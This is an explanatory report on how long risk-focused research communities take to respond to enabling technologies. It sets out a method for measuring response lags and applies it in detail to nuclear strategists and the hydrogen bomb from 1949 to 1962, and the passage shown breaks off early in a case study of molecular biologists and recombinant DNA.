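# How quickly risk-focused fields have responded to new enabling technologies

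## What counts as a response, and when the delay begins

In this report, a *risk-focused field* is a research community that exists largely to foresee or reduce a danger. Nuclear strategists, for example, study how a war might start and what would deter it, and computer security researchers look for ways an attacker could get into a machine. The term also covers scientists who take on such work for a time because their own discovery alarms them, as molecular biologists did in the 1970s. An *enabling technology* is a technical advance that makes a whole class of new capabilities practical. It also brings new dangers and makes some of the field's knowledge out of date. This report is about how long the field then takes to change its work.

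AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The question has come up because critics say alignment researchers turned late to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.

Measuring a response time in years requires a start date and an end date, and there are several plausible choices for each. Studies of the delay between medical research and patient care have had the same problem. Health policy papers often repeat that research takes 17 years on average to reach the clinic. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, looked for measurements of such delays and found 23 papers, few of them comparable. Three sources had arrived at 17 years by measuring different things. One added together delays from separate studies of separate stages, from original research to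 implementation. Another traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations and got 13 to 21 years, depending on the treatment. In the third, 17 years was the upper limit for the time from drug discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suspect that the figures may agree partly because citation indexes and memories don't reach much further back than that, which limits the delays anyone can measure.

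Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, then tried to build a better method for measuring delays and tested it on seven case studies. For British smoking policy, the delay was 26 years from the first evidence that smoking harms health to the ban on television advertising, and 54 years from the same evidence to a wider advertising ban. It was 39 years from the first evidence on passive smoking to widespread smoking bans. Some of the dates are estimates, but better dates would not make the three figures agree. They concede that the choice of a start point is "to some extent arbitrary", and it has a major effect on the total.

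### Start dates and response markers

The response lag is a subtraction:

response lag = date of the response marker − start date

The lag is the time from one event, the *start date*, to another, the *response marker*. A negative lag means the response came first.

The delay can be measured from four start dates. *Conception* is when somebody works out that the technology could exist. *Feasibility known to insiders* is when only a small group has good reason to think it will work, from a calculation or a closed trial. *Public demonstration* is when anyone who reads the journals or the newspapers can know that it works. *Wide use* begins when enough people have the technology for its danger to be part of ordinary life.

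The response has five markers. A *first warning* is a datable statement that the technology is dangerous. A *first analysis* explains how the harm would come about, how large it might be and what would reduce it. *Joint action* is a step the field takes as a body, whether a published call, a conference or a *moratorium* (an agreed pause on a defined class of work). *Rules or doctrine* are official measures such as a regulation, a safety standard or a military plan. *Reorientation* occurs when most of the field's new work starts from the new technology.

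Some of these are much easier to date than others. Hanney and colleagues began with nearly 200 possible markers and kept the 11 that had a clear date, mattered for the delay and left a trace in generally available sources. Conferences and regulations fit these criteria well because each leaves a dated document. Reorientation fits them poorly because dating it requires deciding which papers belong to the field and then counting them. Conception is often no easier to date, since an idea can appear only in private letters for years before it is published.

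What the lag measures depends on the start date and the marker chosen. The lag from conception to first warning measures foresight, while the lag from public demonstration to first analysis measures how quickly a field picks up publicly available news. The time from public demonstration to reorientation shows how fast researchers move their labour. A regulator will care more about the years from wide use to rules, because the public lived with the danger unprotected during that time. The date when insiders knew a technology was feasible is a fair start for measuring their own response, but not that of people from whom they withheld the knowledge.

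### An invented history

Suppose that in 1950 a meteorologist thinks of a way to steer storms. In 1955 an engineer at her institute warns in print that a storm turned away from one coast will hit another. In 1960 a closed trial over open sea succeeds, and a few dozen people know about it. In 1965 a government steers a hurricane away from a port on live television, and later that year flood researchers publish the first analysis of who would be flooded. The broadcast is a *trigger event*, meaning an accident, test, attack or publication that sets off a response to a danger some people already knew about. In 1970 flood researchers hold a conference and call for a halt. By 1975 a dozen countries steer storms routinely, and most new research on floods takes this as given. A treaty follows in 1980.

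The table gives the lag in years for every pairing.

| Start date | First warning (1955) | First analysis (1965) | Joint action (1970) | Rules (1980) | Reorientation (1975) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conception (1950) | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Feasibility known to insiders (1960) | −5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Public demonstration (1965) | −10 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Wide use (1975) | −20 | −10 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

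All twenty figures are correct, though seven exceed ten years and five are below zero. A critic and a defender of the flood researchers might agree on every event and still describe the response differently. The critic could say that the researchers took 15 years to reorient, counting from the closed trial. The defender could reply that they called for a halt five years before the technology came into wide use.

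### Inventors and outsiders

The fair start date depends largely on who is responding. Inventors who worry about their own discovery know about it first, so their delay can reasonably begin when they conceive the idea or when insiders see that it is feasible. A separate community has to hear of the technology and then learn enough technical detail to say something useful. For that community, the earliest reasonable start is usually the public demonstration, unless the information was readily available sooner.

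The physicist Leó Szilárd is the standard example of an inventor who moved early. Katja Grace examined his story for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and cautions that they had not been separately vetted. Szilárd secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon existed, so the lag measured from the weapon is minus 11 years. It is less certain whether the patent counts as a response. He may have wanted to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and the patent achieved neither. He later had more success persuading colleagues to withhold sensitive results from publication, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. By Grace's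 account, that paper led several powers to start weapons programmes. A single colleague can end an inventor's head start, which is one reason to date joint action separately from the first warning.

The history of asbestos shows how the measured delay depends on when counting starts. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust injured the people who breathed it, and the UK government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume on fourteen hazards, opens with that hundred-year gap. For each hazard, the agency asked contributors to date the first credible scientific warning and then the main actions or inactions that followed. That is a sensible way to study governments, but the first warning is itself a response, so the method leaves out the time before it. Asbestos came into use around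 the middle of the nineteenth century, some 45 years before the first warning and nearly 150 years before the ban.

### Late and wrong

The length of a lag does not show whether the response was any good. The 1975 Asilomar conference, where molecular biologists met over the hazards of recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms), is a famous case of scientists acting early. According to MIRI's summary of a second study by Grace, the specific dangers behind the conference turned out to be effectively nonexistent, and experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known that from the evidence they had. The studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed include a starker case from medicine. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became a standard recommendation six years after a review of supporting evidence, while doctors widely gave another drug, lidocaine,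 as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

Researchers may also examine a new technology early, wrongly judge that it will not amount to much, and carry on as before. The formula then gives their field the same long lag as one that never looked. Faster news from neighbouring fields would help the field that never looked, but not the one that misjudged the technology, which needs better forecasting. Telling the two apart requires checking what the first analysis concluded as well as when it appeared.

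Some delay is also useful. Testing a treatment takes time, and Hanney and colleagues warn against trying to shorten timescales without understanding what happens during them. Some delay is probably useful in research on dangers too, because a field that rebuilt its agenda around every promising technology would spend many years on ones that came to nothing.

### Difficulties of method

The usual ways of choosing which histories to compare bias the result. The fourteen hazards in *Late lessons* were chosen from a range of well-known ones, and the European Environment Agency itself describes them all as "false negatives", meaning hazards that governments treated as harmless until evidence of harm came in. The editors also looked for false positives, meaning precautions that proved unnecessary. Some industry representatives pointed them to a publication with about 25 examples, but did not accept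 an invitation to submit the strongest half dozen. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collected 88 cases that someone had claimed were false positives, though such claims also need checking, as "mistaken" in the title indicates. The European Environment Agency included a chapter on false alarms in its second volume, in 2013.

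A sample of well-known hazards will tend to show long delays, because a hazard that was averted in time seldom becomes well known. Stories of scientific foresight are biased toward short delays. Szilárd and Asilomar, for example, were studied because people already cited them as successes. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) says he chose fields largely because they seemed similar to early research on AI risk and had helpful sources available. This adds another bias, since sources are likely to be best for fields that grew large enough to attract historians. None of these collections includes fields that never responded, because without a warning or a conference there is no second date from which to calculate a delay. The average delay in famous cases is therefore a poor guide to how long fields generally take to respond.

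Hindsight also distorts measured delays, mostly through the choice of start date. The European Environment Agency dates the signal for action on CFCs, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, to 1974, but acknowledges that some may see earlier clues. Its account of cholera in London shows why such clues are hard to weigh. The physician John Snow published evidence in 1849 that polluted water spread the disease. In September 1854 he recommended disabling the Broad Street pump, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. Counting from 1849, the obvious start in hindsight, gives a lag of five years, but it would mean blaming experts for not recognising that Snow was right when most of them saw his idea as one more wrong theory. The Royal College of Physicians had considered it and called it "untenable", and Robert Koch did not announce his discovery of the cholera bacterium until 1884.

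The sociologist William Ogburn called the period between an innovation and society's adjustment to it "cultural lag". Critics attacked the idea for being subjective, as *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts, but many intellectuals kept using it, partly because it let them criticise society while appearing only to measure it. A response lag can be misused in the same way, because choosing its start date requires a judgement about when researchers should have noticed.

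The measured lag also depends on whose response counts. In the invented history, the engineer who gave the first warning was not a flood researcher. If only flood researchers count, the first warning came in 1965 instead of 1955, and the lag from insider feasibility changes from minus five years to plus five.

The birth of bioethics shows how the length of a delay can depend on who counts as part of the field. In the 1960s, new capabilities such as heart transplants raised ethical questions that most American doctors, the presumed authorities on medical ethics, did not want to spend time on. Theologians, philosophers and others took up the questions full-time, and by 1969 they had a research institute, the Hastings Center. In a 2013 history that Muehlhauser quotes at length, Baker reports that in 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical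 ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics, and they taught it largely from the bioethicists' books. If the field is the medical profession, the response took well over a decade and came mainly from outsiders. Counting the bioethicists shortens the delay to a few years, although their field hardly existed when the technology arrived. In Europe, on Baker's account, medical societies never gave up their authority over ethics, so the two definitions would give much the same date there.

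## Nuclear strategists and the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1962

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium. A fusion bomb, also called a hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to force light atoms together, and its designers can raise the yield by adding fuel. The Nagasaki bomb released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT (20 kilotons). The fusion designs of 1951 promised 1 to 25 megatons, a megaton being a thousand kilotons. Blast damage grows more slowly than yield. The radius of a given level of damage goes up roughly as the cube root of the energy, so

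area of damage ∝ yield^(2/3)

By that rule, a 25-megaton bomb, with 1,250 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb, wrecks about 115 times the area. That was enough to cover nearly any city of the time.

Strategists had based their thinking on atomic bombs being scarce. Brodie (1957), in *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War*, explained that when bombs were scarce and an attacker needed many for a decisive result, a defender could hope to shoot down enough bombers to survive. Air forces would still have to fight for control of the sky, and planners would still have to choose carefully among factories, as they had in the Second World War. Fusion bombs cheap enough to make in quantity threatened these assumptions. A single bomb near the centre of a city would stop its industry, whichever factory the planners had chosen.

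### From the first debate to the Bravo test

Physicists had worked on the theory of a fusion bomb since 1942, at low priority. Whether to build one became an urgent question when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. That October the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), recommended against a crash programme. Its members thought the weapon more destructive than any military purpose required, and they feared that an American bomb would prompt a Soviet one. President Truman overruled them in January 1950 and announced that the work would continue.

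Nobody yet knew how to build a practical bomb. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in early 1951 at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. On 1 November 1952 the AEC set off the first full-scale device, known as Mike, on a Pacific island. It released about 10 megatons and left a crater that officials later said could hold fourteen Pentagons. They withheld such details for almost a year and a half. By then the AEC had also carried out the 15-megaton Bravo test, on 1 March 1954. Its radioactive debris fell on Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing crew and made the hydrogen bomb world news.

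People with the right clearance knew from 1951 that a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The first public demonstration was the Bravo test, although newspaper readers had known since 1950 that the government was trying to build one. Wide use, if that means usable bombs on both sides, came a little later. *Nuclear Weapons and Limited Warfare* (Reinhardt, 1964) dates the first Soviet megaton airburst to November 1955 and the American equivalent to the following summer.

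### A study finished before the first test

RAND, a research corporation in Santa Monica that worked mainly for the US Air Force, heard of the design through Ernst Plesset, who ran its physics division and was a friend of Teller. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, Plesset offered the director of Los Alamos a bargain in which RAND would be ready to explain what the bomb meant when the laboratory announced that it would work. Los Alamos supplied data late in 1951. Plesset picked three colleagues, the economist Charles Hitch, the missile specialist James Lipp and the political scientist Bernard Brodie, and they began work in December. Other RAND physicists did calculations for them without knowing that the project existed.

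Plesset drew circles to show how far blast, heat and radiation would reach, and the others laid them over maps of cities, industrial districts and battlefields. Lipp, who worked on the battlefields, estimated nearly two million dead in Western Europe even on favourable assumptions, and he left the project after three weeks. In March 1952, more than seven months before the first test, RAND briefed the Air Staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and Strategic Air Command (SAC), the long-range bomber force that would have to drop the bombs. The secretaries of defense and state and President Truman also heard the briefing that month.

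RAND set down the results that July in a summary report, R-237, and several technical memoranda. Memorandum RM-868, *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense* (Hitch and Capron, 1952), has the fullest treatment of strategy and most of the arithmetic. Hitch and Capron assumed bombs of up to 25 megatons that existing or planned aircraft could carry. According to the Los Alamos data, each would require about twice as much in scarce materials as the standard atomic bomb. They also assumed that the Soviet Union would have such bombs in about five years.

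With the hydrogen bomb, accuracy nearly stopped mattering. Hitch and Capron calculated that if half of all bombs fell more than 8,000 feet from the target, destroying a sturdy target such as a steel plant would take about 18 fission bombs of 150 kilotons, or between one and two fusion bombs of 25 megatons. The choice of targets also mattered less. They listed 72 Soviet plants in five industries that fewer than 60 bombs could destroy, and found that the attack would kill about 15 million people as a side effect. Attacking a shorter list that avoided the big cities would still kill about 7 million.

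They then estimated the deaths if each side aimed 50 bombs at the other's largest cities.

| Size of each bomb | Soviet deaths | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 megatons | 22.4 million | 22.6 million |
| 25 megatons | 25.2 million | 34.3 million |

These are upper estimates. Hitch and Capron left out warning, shelters, evacuation and aiming errors, and they said that they were showing orders of magnitude and not making a forecast. (The American Heritage account has 35 million Soviet dead from 55 bombs. That is close to the memorandum's figure for the United States, so the retelling may have swapped the two countries.)

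The fusion bomb helped the Soviet Union more than the United States. The United States could probably already cripple Soviet industry with fission bombs, so for Americans the fusion bomb was insurance. The Soviets had fewer bombs and no advance bases, and they faced a larger economy that could better absorb losses. With 50 fusion bombs, they could keep the United States from mobilising for war at all, even if they used them with little skill.

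Hitch and Capron assessed the possible defences. They thought the country could afford a much stronger air defence, even at ten billion dollars a year, but a handful of bombers that got through would still do enormous damage. Dispersing cities and industry would absorb the economy's whole surplus for most of a decade. Ordinary blast shelters would cut deaths from a 5-megaton bomb by a third, but deaths from a 25-megaton bomb by less than a tenth. Any of these measures would take about five years to put in place, which was all the time they thought the country had.

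The remaining option was to prevent the attack. Soviet leaders would hold back if they expected American bombers to survive and strike in return, so protecting SAC from a surprise attack became the "absolute priority". RAND gave the same advice in the summary report and also concluded that large attacks on cities by both sides would amount to national suicide. A government at war would therefore have to limit its aims as well as its weapons, and "total victory might become an obsolete concept." RAND still ended the report by urging the government to develop the bomb as fast as it could.

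Officials accepted the parts of the briefings that suited them. According to American Heritage, the damage figures stunned them, and many liked Brodie's suggestion that hydrogen bombs could stop a Soviet army in the field. Few accepted his deeper point, that bombing Soviet cities no longer served any purpose. The analysis came early enough to warn the government, but the briefings also sped up the weapon's development by helping to win support for building it and for a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore.

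### What the analysts missed

Neither document mentions fallout, the radioactive debris that comes down after a nuclear explosion, in its released text, though censors deleted some passages. RAND listed three ways nuclear weapons destroy: blast, heat and gamma radiation. This gamma radiation comes from the explosion itself, and the analysts had just decided that an earlier estimate of it was far too high.

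The omission mattered even on RAND's own assumptions. Heavy fallout close to the target comes from a fireball that touches the ground and draws up soil. RAND assumed a 25-megaton bomb would go off at 5,000 to 8,000 feet. The Mike fireball turned out to be about three and a half miles across, a radius of more than 9,000 feet. The fireball from RAND's larger bomb would almost certainly have touched the ground.

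RAND had already hosted Project Sunshine, a secret study of the worldwide spread of long-lived radioactive fallout, in the summer of 1953, before Bravo. Bravo exposed a more immediate danger, which Brodie later described as fallout of "dangerous and even lethal intensity" over thousands of square miles, up to 200 miles or more downwind.

Fallout invalidated part of the advice of 1952. Hitch and Capron had wanted plans to evacuate cities before or during an attack, but the countryside downwind was no longer safe. They had also suggested storing food in places the enemy would not bomb, but those places might now be unreachable for weeks. Brodie warned that in the crowded north-east of the United States, fallout from several cities could overlap and cover both town and country. Using hydrogen bombs to destroy Soviet armies in Europe also looked worse, since the wind would carry fallout over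 the people the bombs were meant to protect. Outside the strategic community, the Bravo test gave the campaign for a nuclear test ban its main argument.

The strategists studied the hydrogen bomb's blast and fire before the weapon existed, but the released documents suggest that they learned about lethal fallout from an accident. A single figure for how quickly they responded to the bomb would hide this difference.

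### How secrecy changed the pace

RAND could analyze the hydrogen bomb before the official announcements only because its staff had the necessary clearances and Plesset was a friend of Teller. The AEC had refused the clearances until 1947, when the Air Force general Curtis LeMay pressed for them. Even inside RAND's building, an electronic door separated the physicists from the other divisions.

Reinhardt saw the opposite effect at the Army's Command and General Staff College, where he was an instructor developing lessons on the battlefield use of atomic bombs. Data on the bombs' effects were highly classified, and in early 1950 he got permission to study a top-secret manuscript on the subject. About six months later, the AEC and the Department of Defense published the same manuscript openly, with only technical revisions. The Army issued its first field manual on tactical atomic weapons in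 November 1951 as a confidential document. According to Reinhardt, the first commercial book on atomic tactics appeared in August 1953, and Army schools got unclassified reference data only in the spring of 1954.

Officers had just won the right to discuss fission bombs openly when fusion bombs made much of that discussion obsolete. Reinhardt judged that Army and air tactics were further behind technology at the end of the Korean War in 1953 than they had been in the late 1940s.

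Secrecy also kept the facts from people who had time to think about them. Cannon (1989), in *The Development of the American Theory of Limited War, 1945-63*, quotes a complaint from the period that only the highest officials could legitimately know all the relevant facts, and that they were too busy to think the problem through. But classification cannot explain the whole public delay. Truman had announced the project in 1950, so writers could already ask what would follow if both sides built the bomb. Cannon, an Army major, reports that few people were willing to consider a Soviet fusion bomb until one existed.

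### The limited-war argument

Brodie wrote publicly about the hydrogen bomb in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1954. In the RAND paper behind the article, *Military Implications of Nuclear Weapon Developments* (1953), he asked whether existing aircraft could carry fusion bombs, how powerful the bombs would be and how much they would cost compared with fission bombs. RAND had answered the same questions for officials 22 months earlier.

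That same month Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced the policy soon known as massive retaliation. The United States would rely on its power to strike back with nuclear weapons at places of its own choosing, rather than keep enough troops to meet every Communist attack where it happened. President Eisenhower chose this policy partly because he believed the economy could not support large conventional forces indefinitely. But the Soviet Union had tested its own thermonuclear device in August 1953, and critics doubted anyone would believe that the United States would risk New York over a border war in Asia.

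William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, developed that doubt in a 1954 paper on what deterrence requires, and Brodie wrote a magazine article that autumn called "Unlimited Weapons and Limited War". They argued, roughly, that a war between two thermonuclear powers would destroy both, so neither would readily start one over a small prize. An opponent who understood this could take small prizes one at a time. A government that had prepared only for total war would then have to give way or start a war that would destroy it. To avoid that choice, it needed forces that could fight for modest aims and an enemy who would recognise limits on where the fighting took place, which weapons each side used and what each side attacked.

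Kaufmann went furthest in describing how such a war might end. The United States, as the defender, would have to stop the enemy on the battlefield, inflict heavier losses than it suffered, and convince the enemy that switching to another form of combat would not improve the result. The aim was to wear the enemy down until going on seemed futile, as had more or less happened in Korea.

Cannon finds that the theory had made little progress by the end of 1954. In 1957 two books set the terms of the later debate. In *Limited War*, the political scientist Robert Osgood argued that Americans treated peace and war as opposites and, once at war, let military aims displace political ones. He argued that political leaders should decide the purpose of a war and limit the fighting to what that purpose required. Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* nearly became a best-seller. He argued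 that small nuclear weapons, together with a doctrine for using them, could give the United States an option between surrender and catastrophe.

Critics replied that the limits would not hold. Soviet writers maintained that any small nuclear war would grow into a big one. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that limits in war depend on both sides seeing the same line without having to negotiate it. This was a particular problem for Kissinger because nuclear weapons come in every size, so the only line everybody can see is between using none and using some.

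Reinhardt, who had joined RAND, recounts that in war games, permission to use nuclear weapons sometimes took days to arrive, and by then the invaders had reached towns full of friendly civilians. Players joked about a new principle of war, that "it is much easier to annihilate our friends than our enemies." When both sides used the weapons, the likely result was a very destructive local stalemate in which the country under attack suffered more than the aggressor.

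These objections weaken the case for limited nuclear war far more than the case for limited war in general. A war fought with conventional weapons does not cross Schelling's line between conventional and nuclear weapons. The Korean War had not crossed it, though one war is thin evidence. Kissinger himself had moved towards supporting stronger conventional forces by 1960.

### Vulnerable bombers and the turn to arms control

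The other main conclusion of 1952, that SAC had to survive a surprise attack, took longer to reach the public. Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND analyst who did most to develop it, had started from the practical question of where the Air Force should put its bombers. He, Hoffman and colleagues wanted to work out what makes a good strategic base and apply the answer to the bomber force planned for 1956 to 1961. Their classified study, finished in 1954, is best known for warning that bombers at overseas bases near the Soviet Union would be easy to destroy on the ground. The analysts preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and use foreign bases mainly for refuelling.

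This worry did not begin with the hydrogen bomb. Hitch and Capron had noted in 1952 that the Air Force already knew how exposed SAC was to atomic attack, and that the remedies would be much the same against either kind of bomb. The combination of megaton warheads and missiles made the problem worse. In the RAND paper *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (February 1954), Wohlstetter and Hoffman concluded that every defence planned for SAC in the 1950s would fail against intercontinental missiles. They added that a fairly modest number of missiles could destroy most of the force, and that an exposed force would invite the attack it was there to deter. A further RAND report in 1956 cited recent Soviet megaton tests and new long-range bombers, and warned that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent any sizable reply.

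Wohlstetter made the case publicly in January 1959, in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in *Foreign Affairs*. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans were worried about Soviet rockets. Wohlstetter disputed many writers' assumption that neither side would dare attack if both had hydrogen bombs. To retaliate, the force that survived a first strike would have to receive its orders, reach the Soviet Union, get past the defences and destroy its targets. Any of these steps could fail, and new technology kept changing how likely each was to succeed.

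The article came six and a half years after Hitch and Capron had written that protecting SAC was the country's first priority. By then, the practical advice had become more detailed. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* recommended dispersing bombers among airfields inside the United States in an emergency, keeping others in the air, and building more launchers that could withstand a nearby explosion. It also suggested locks that would release a weapon only with a code from a responsible command.

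This work implied that the United States would benefit if the enemy's bombers were safe from attack, which no earlier strategist would have counted as an American interest. If each side's bombers could destroy the other's on the ground, each had a reason to strike first in a crisis, and each knew that the other had the same reason. Making one's own force safe would calm both sides, and so would leaving the enemy's force safe. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its autumn 1960 issue to arms control, and in 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. They used "arms control" to mean any military cooperation between potential enemies that made war less likely, less violent or less expensive to prepare for. Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race* appeared in Britain the same year.

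### War plans

In March 1954, the month of the Bravo test, SAC briefed about thirty military officers on its plan for war with the Soviet Union. MacKenzie describes the briefing in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, using the record of a Navy captain who attended. Under the plan, 735 bombers would cross the Soviet warning screen at the same moment and destroy airfields and cities on their way in. The captain had the impression that hardly any of the country would be left. SAC had heard RAND's briefing two years before, including the argument that exchanges on this scale could serve no political aim.

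Lewis (1981), in *Strategic bombing and the thermonuclear breakthrough*, attributes such plans to a break in the chain of planning, in which national aims should determine military missions and missions should determine forces. Strategic bombing had lost that connection before the hydrogen bomb existed. Bombing in the Second World War achieved less than its supporters had promised. Some of them hoped that atomic bombs would make up the difference, but on Lewis's reading an atomic attack would probably not have knocked the Soviet Union out of a major war. Fusion bombs seemed to solve the technical problem because they could destroy anything, so planners had even less need to ask what the destruction would achieve.

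Some of RAND's own work supports Lewis. Hitch and Capron told the Air Force in a memorandum that its bombing campaign would be certain to succeed with the new bomb. They also showed how terrible that success would be, but a planner could accept every figure in the memorandum and still keep the old mission.

Still, the plans had some reasoning behind them. SAC wanted to destroy Soviet bombers before they took off, and Brodie agreed in 1957 that in any unrestricted nuclear war the enemy's air force had to be attacked first. He doubted that this would spare anybody, because many airfields were near cities and attackers might choose very large bombs. Faster research would not have shortened the delay, because SAC's commanders had heard the new analysis early and either disagreed with it or had no reason to act on it.

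The first plan to combine the nuclear forces of all the services, completed in 1960, still provided for one enormous attack. This changed after Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in 1961 and brought in several RAND analysts, including Hitch, who became the Pentagon's comptroller. McNamara's staff gave the president more choices than a single all-out strike and argued for stronger conventional forces. In a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, McNamara said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim first at military forces and try to spare cities. Brodie had been considering similar ideas since 1951.

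### Korea and the Soviet arsenal as rival causes

The hydrogen bomb may get too much credit for all this. In April 1950 NSC-68, a government review of American strategy, already foresaw limited Communist attacks for which atomic retaliation would be out of proportion, and it predicted a nuclear stalemate with the Soviet Union by 1954. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and Americans spent three years fighting a war with limits on its territory, weapons and aims. Cannon shows how heavily the later theorists drew on that experience, and he identifies Dulles's speech as the event that got them writing.

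Before he knew about the new hydrogen bomb design, Brodie had concluded that bombing Soviet cities would only lead to the destruction of American ones. He reached this view in 1950 and 1951, while reviewing target plans for the Air Force chief of staff. In the autumn of 1951, a Californian study in which Oppenheimer took part also recommended that the United States "bring the battle back to the battlefield".

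Hitch and Capron roughly estimated that 250 large fission bombs could kill about 20 million Americans, about as many as 40 fusion bombs of 5 megatons each. This suggests that even without the hydrogen bomb, total war would have looked close to suicidal once the Soviet Union had a few hundred fission bombs and the aircraft to deliver them.

The Korean War ended in July 1953 without producing much theory, and serious public writing began in 1954. The timing is not enough to show that the hydrogen bomb prompted this writing, because the Soviet thermonuclear test, Dulles's speech and Bravo all came within eight months of one another and their effects cannot be separated by date. The reasoning in the texts is better evidence. Brodie readily identified what was new about fusion, which ended the argument over industrial targets and most hopes of air defence. Kaufmann's advice on how to fight and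 settle a limited war, by contrast, reads like a description of Korea.

The most plausible reading is that Korea gave strategists a model for limited war, the Soviet arsenal created the need for it, and the hydrogen bomb made that need hard to deny. The RAND study of 1952 is therefore the clearest evidence of how quickly strategists responded to the hydrogen bomb itself, since they undertook it specifically to respond to the bomb. The books of 1957 are weaker evidence, and they appeared seven years after the invasion of South Korea.

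### The lag for each response

The first warning came from Oppenheimer's committee in October 1949. Its members were scientists, many of them veterans of the wartime bomb programme. If only strategists count, the first warning and the first analysis both came in the briefings of March 1952. The first public analysis by one of these strategists was Brodie's article of January 1954. The date of the field's reorientation is a matter of judgement, since nobody seems to have counted the papers, but mid-1957 is reasonable because by then the leading books started from the assumption that both sides had thermonuclear weapons. Strategists took no joint action like a moratorium, and the nearest equivalent is the collective arms control work of autumn 1960. The table uses McNamara's speech of June 1962 as the date for doctrine. Lags are rounded to the nearest year.

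| Start date | First warning (Oct 1949) | First analysis, secret (Mar 1952) | First analysis, public (Jan 1954) | Reorientation (mid-1957) | Joint action (autumn 1960) | Doctrine (June 1962) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee debate (Oct 1949) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Design breakthrough (early 1951) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Mike test (Nov 1952) | −3 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Bravo test (Mar 1954) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8 |

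Insiders finished an analysis about one year after a workable design existed. Outsiders had their first analysis about two months before Bravo, but only because its author had been an insider. Reorientation came roughly three years after the public demonstration, and SAC's plans changed several years after that. The doctrine column depends most on which event is chosen. Massive retaliation was also a doctrine for the thermonuclear age, and using Dulles's speech instead of McNamara's would cut every figure in that column by more than eight years.

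## Molecular biologists and recombinant DNA, 1970 to 1982

Several of the molecular biologists who called for a halt to the most worrying experiments with recombinant DNA in the early 1970s had invented the technique. Their field therefore did not have to learn about it from outsiders, unlike nuclear strategists, who had to learn about the hydrogen bomb from the physicists who designed it.

### Putting foreign genes into bacteria

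DNA is the long molecule that carries genes. Biologists join pieces of it from different organisms with enzymes taken from bacteria. A restriction enzyme cuts DNA at a particular sequence of chemical letters, and another enzyme, a ligase, seals cut pieces together. The restriction enzyme EcoRI cuts at the sequence GAATTC and leaves four unpaired letters, AATT, at each cut end. Biologists call these ends sticky because each will pair with any other end that EcoRI has cut. Frog DNA cut with EcoRI will therefore join bacterial DNA cut with the same enzyme as readily as it joins other frog DNA.

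To clone a gene, or make many copies of it, a biologist puts the joined molecule into a bacterium. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves separately from the main chromosome. When a plasmid copies itself, it also copies any foreign gene spliced into it, so one bacterium grows into a colony of millions with the same gene. If the bacteria can also read the gene, they will make the protein it encodes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces this scheme to November 1969, when Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed it in writing and suggested using bacteria to manufacture human hormones.

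Biologists preferred to work with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, which they had studied for decades. It lives in the human gut, where it swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

### An experiment that Berg gave up

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a new graduate student, joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford to work on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. She planned to splice SV40 genes into a plasmid, copy them in *E. coli* and return them to mammalian cells, where she could study what each gene did. The work might show how a virus makes a cell cancerous.

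Biologists had reason to be wary of SV40. It makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. It had also contaminated some early polio vaccine because manufacturers grew the vaccine in monkey kidney cells. Many people who received the vaccine had antibodies to the virus.

In June 1971 Mertz described her plan during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a biology laboratory on Long Island. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) dates the call to 28 June. Donald Fredrickson is well informed about these events but not neutral, since he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

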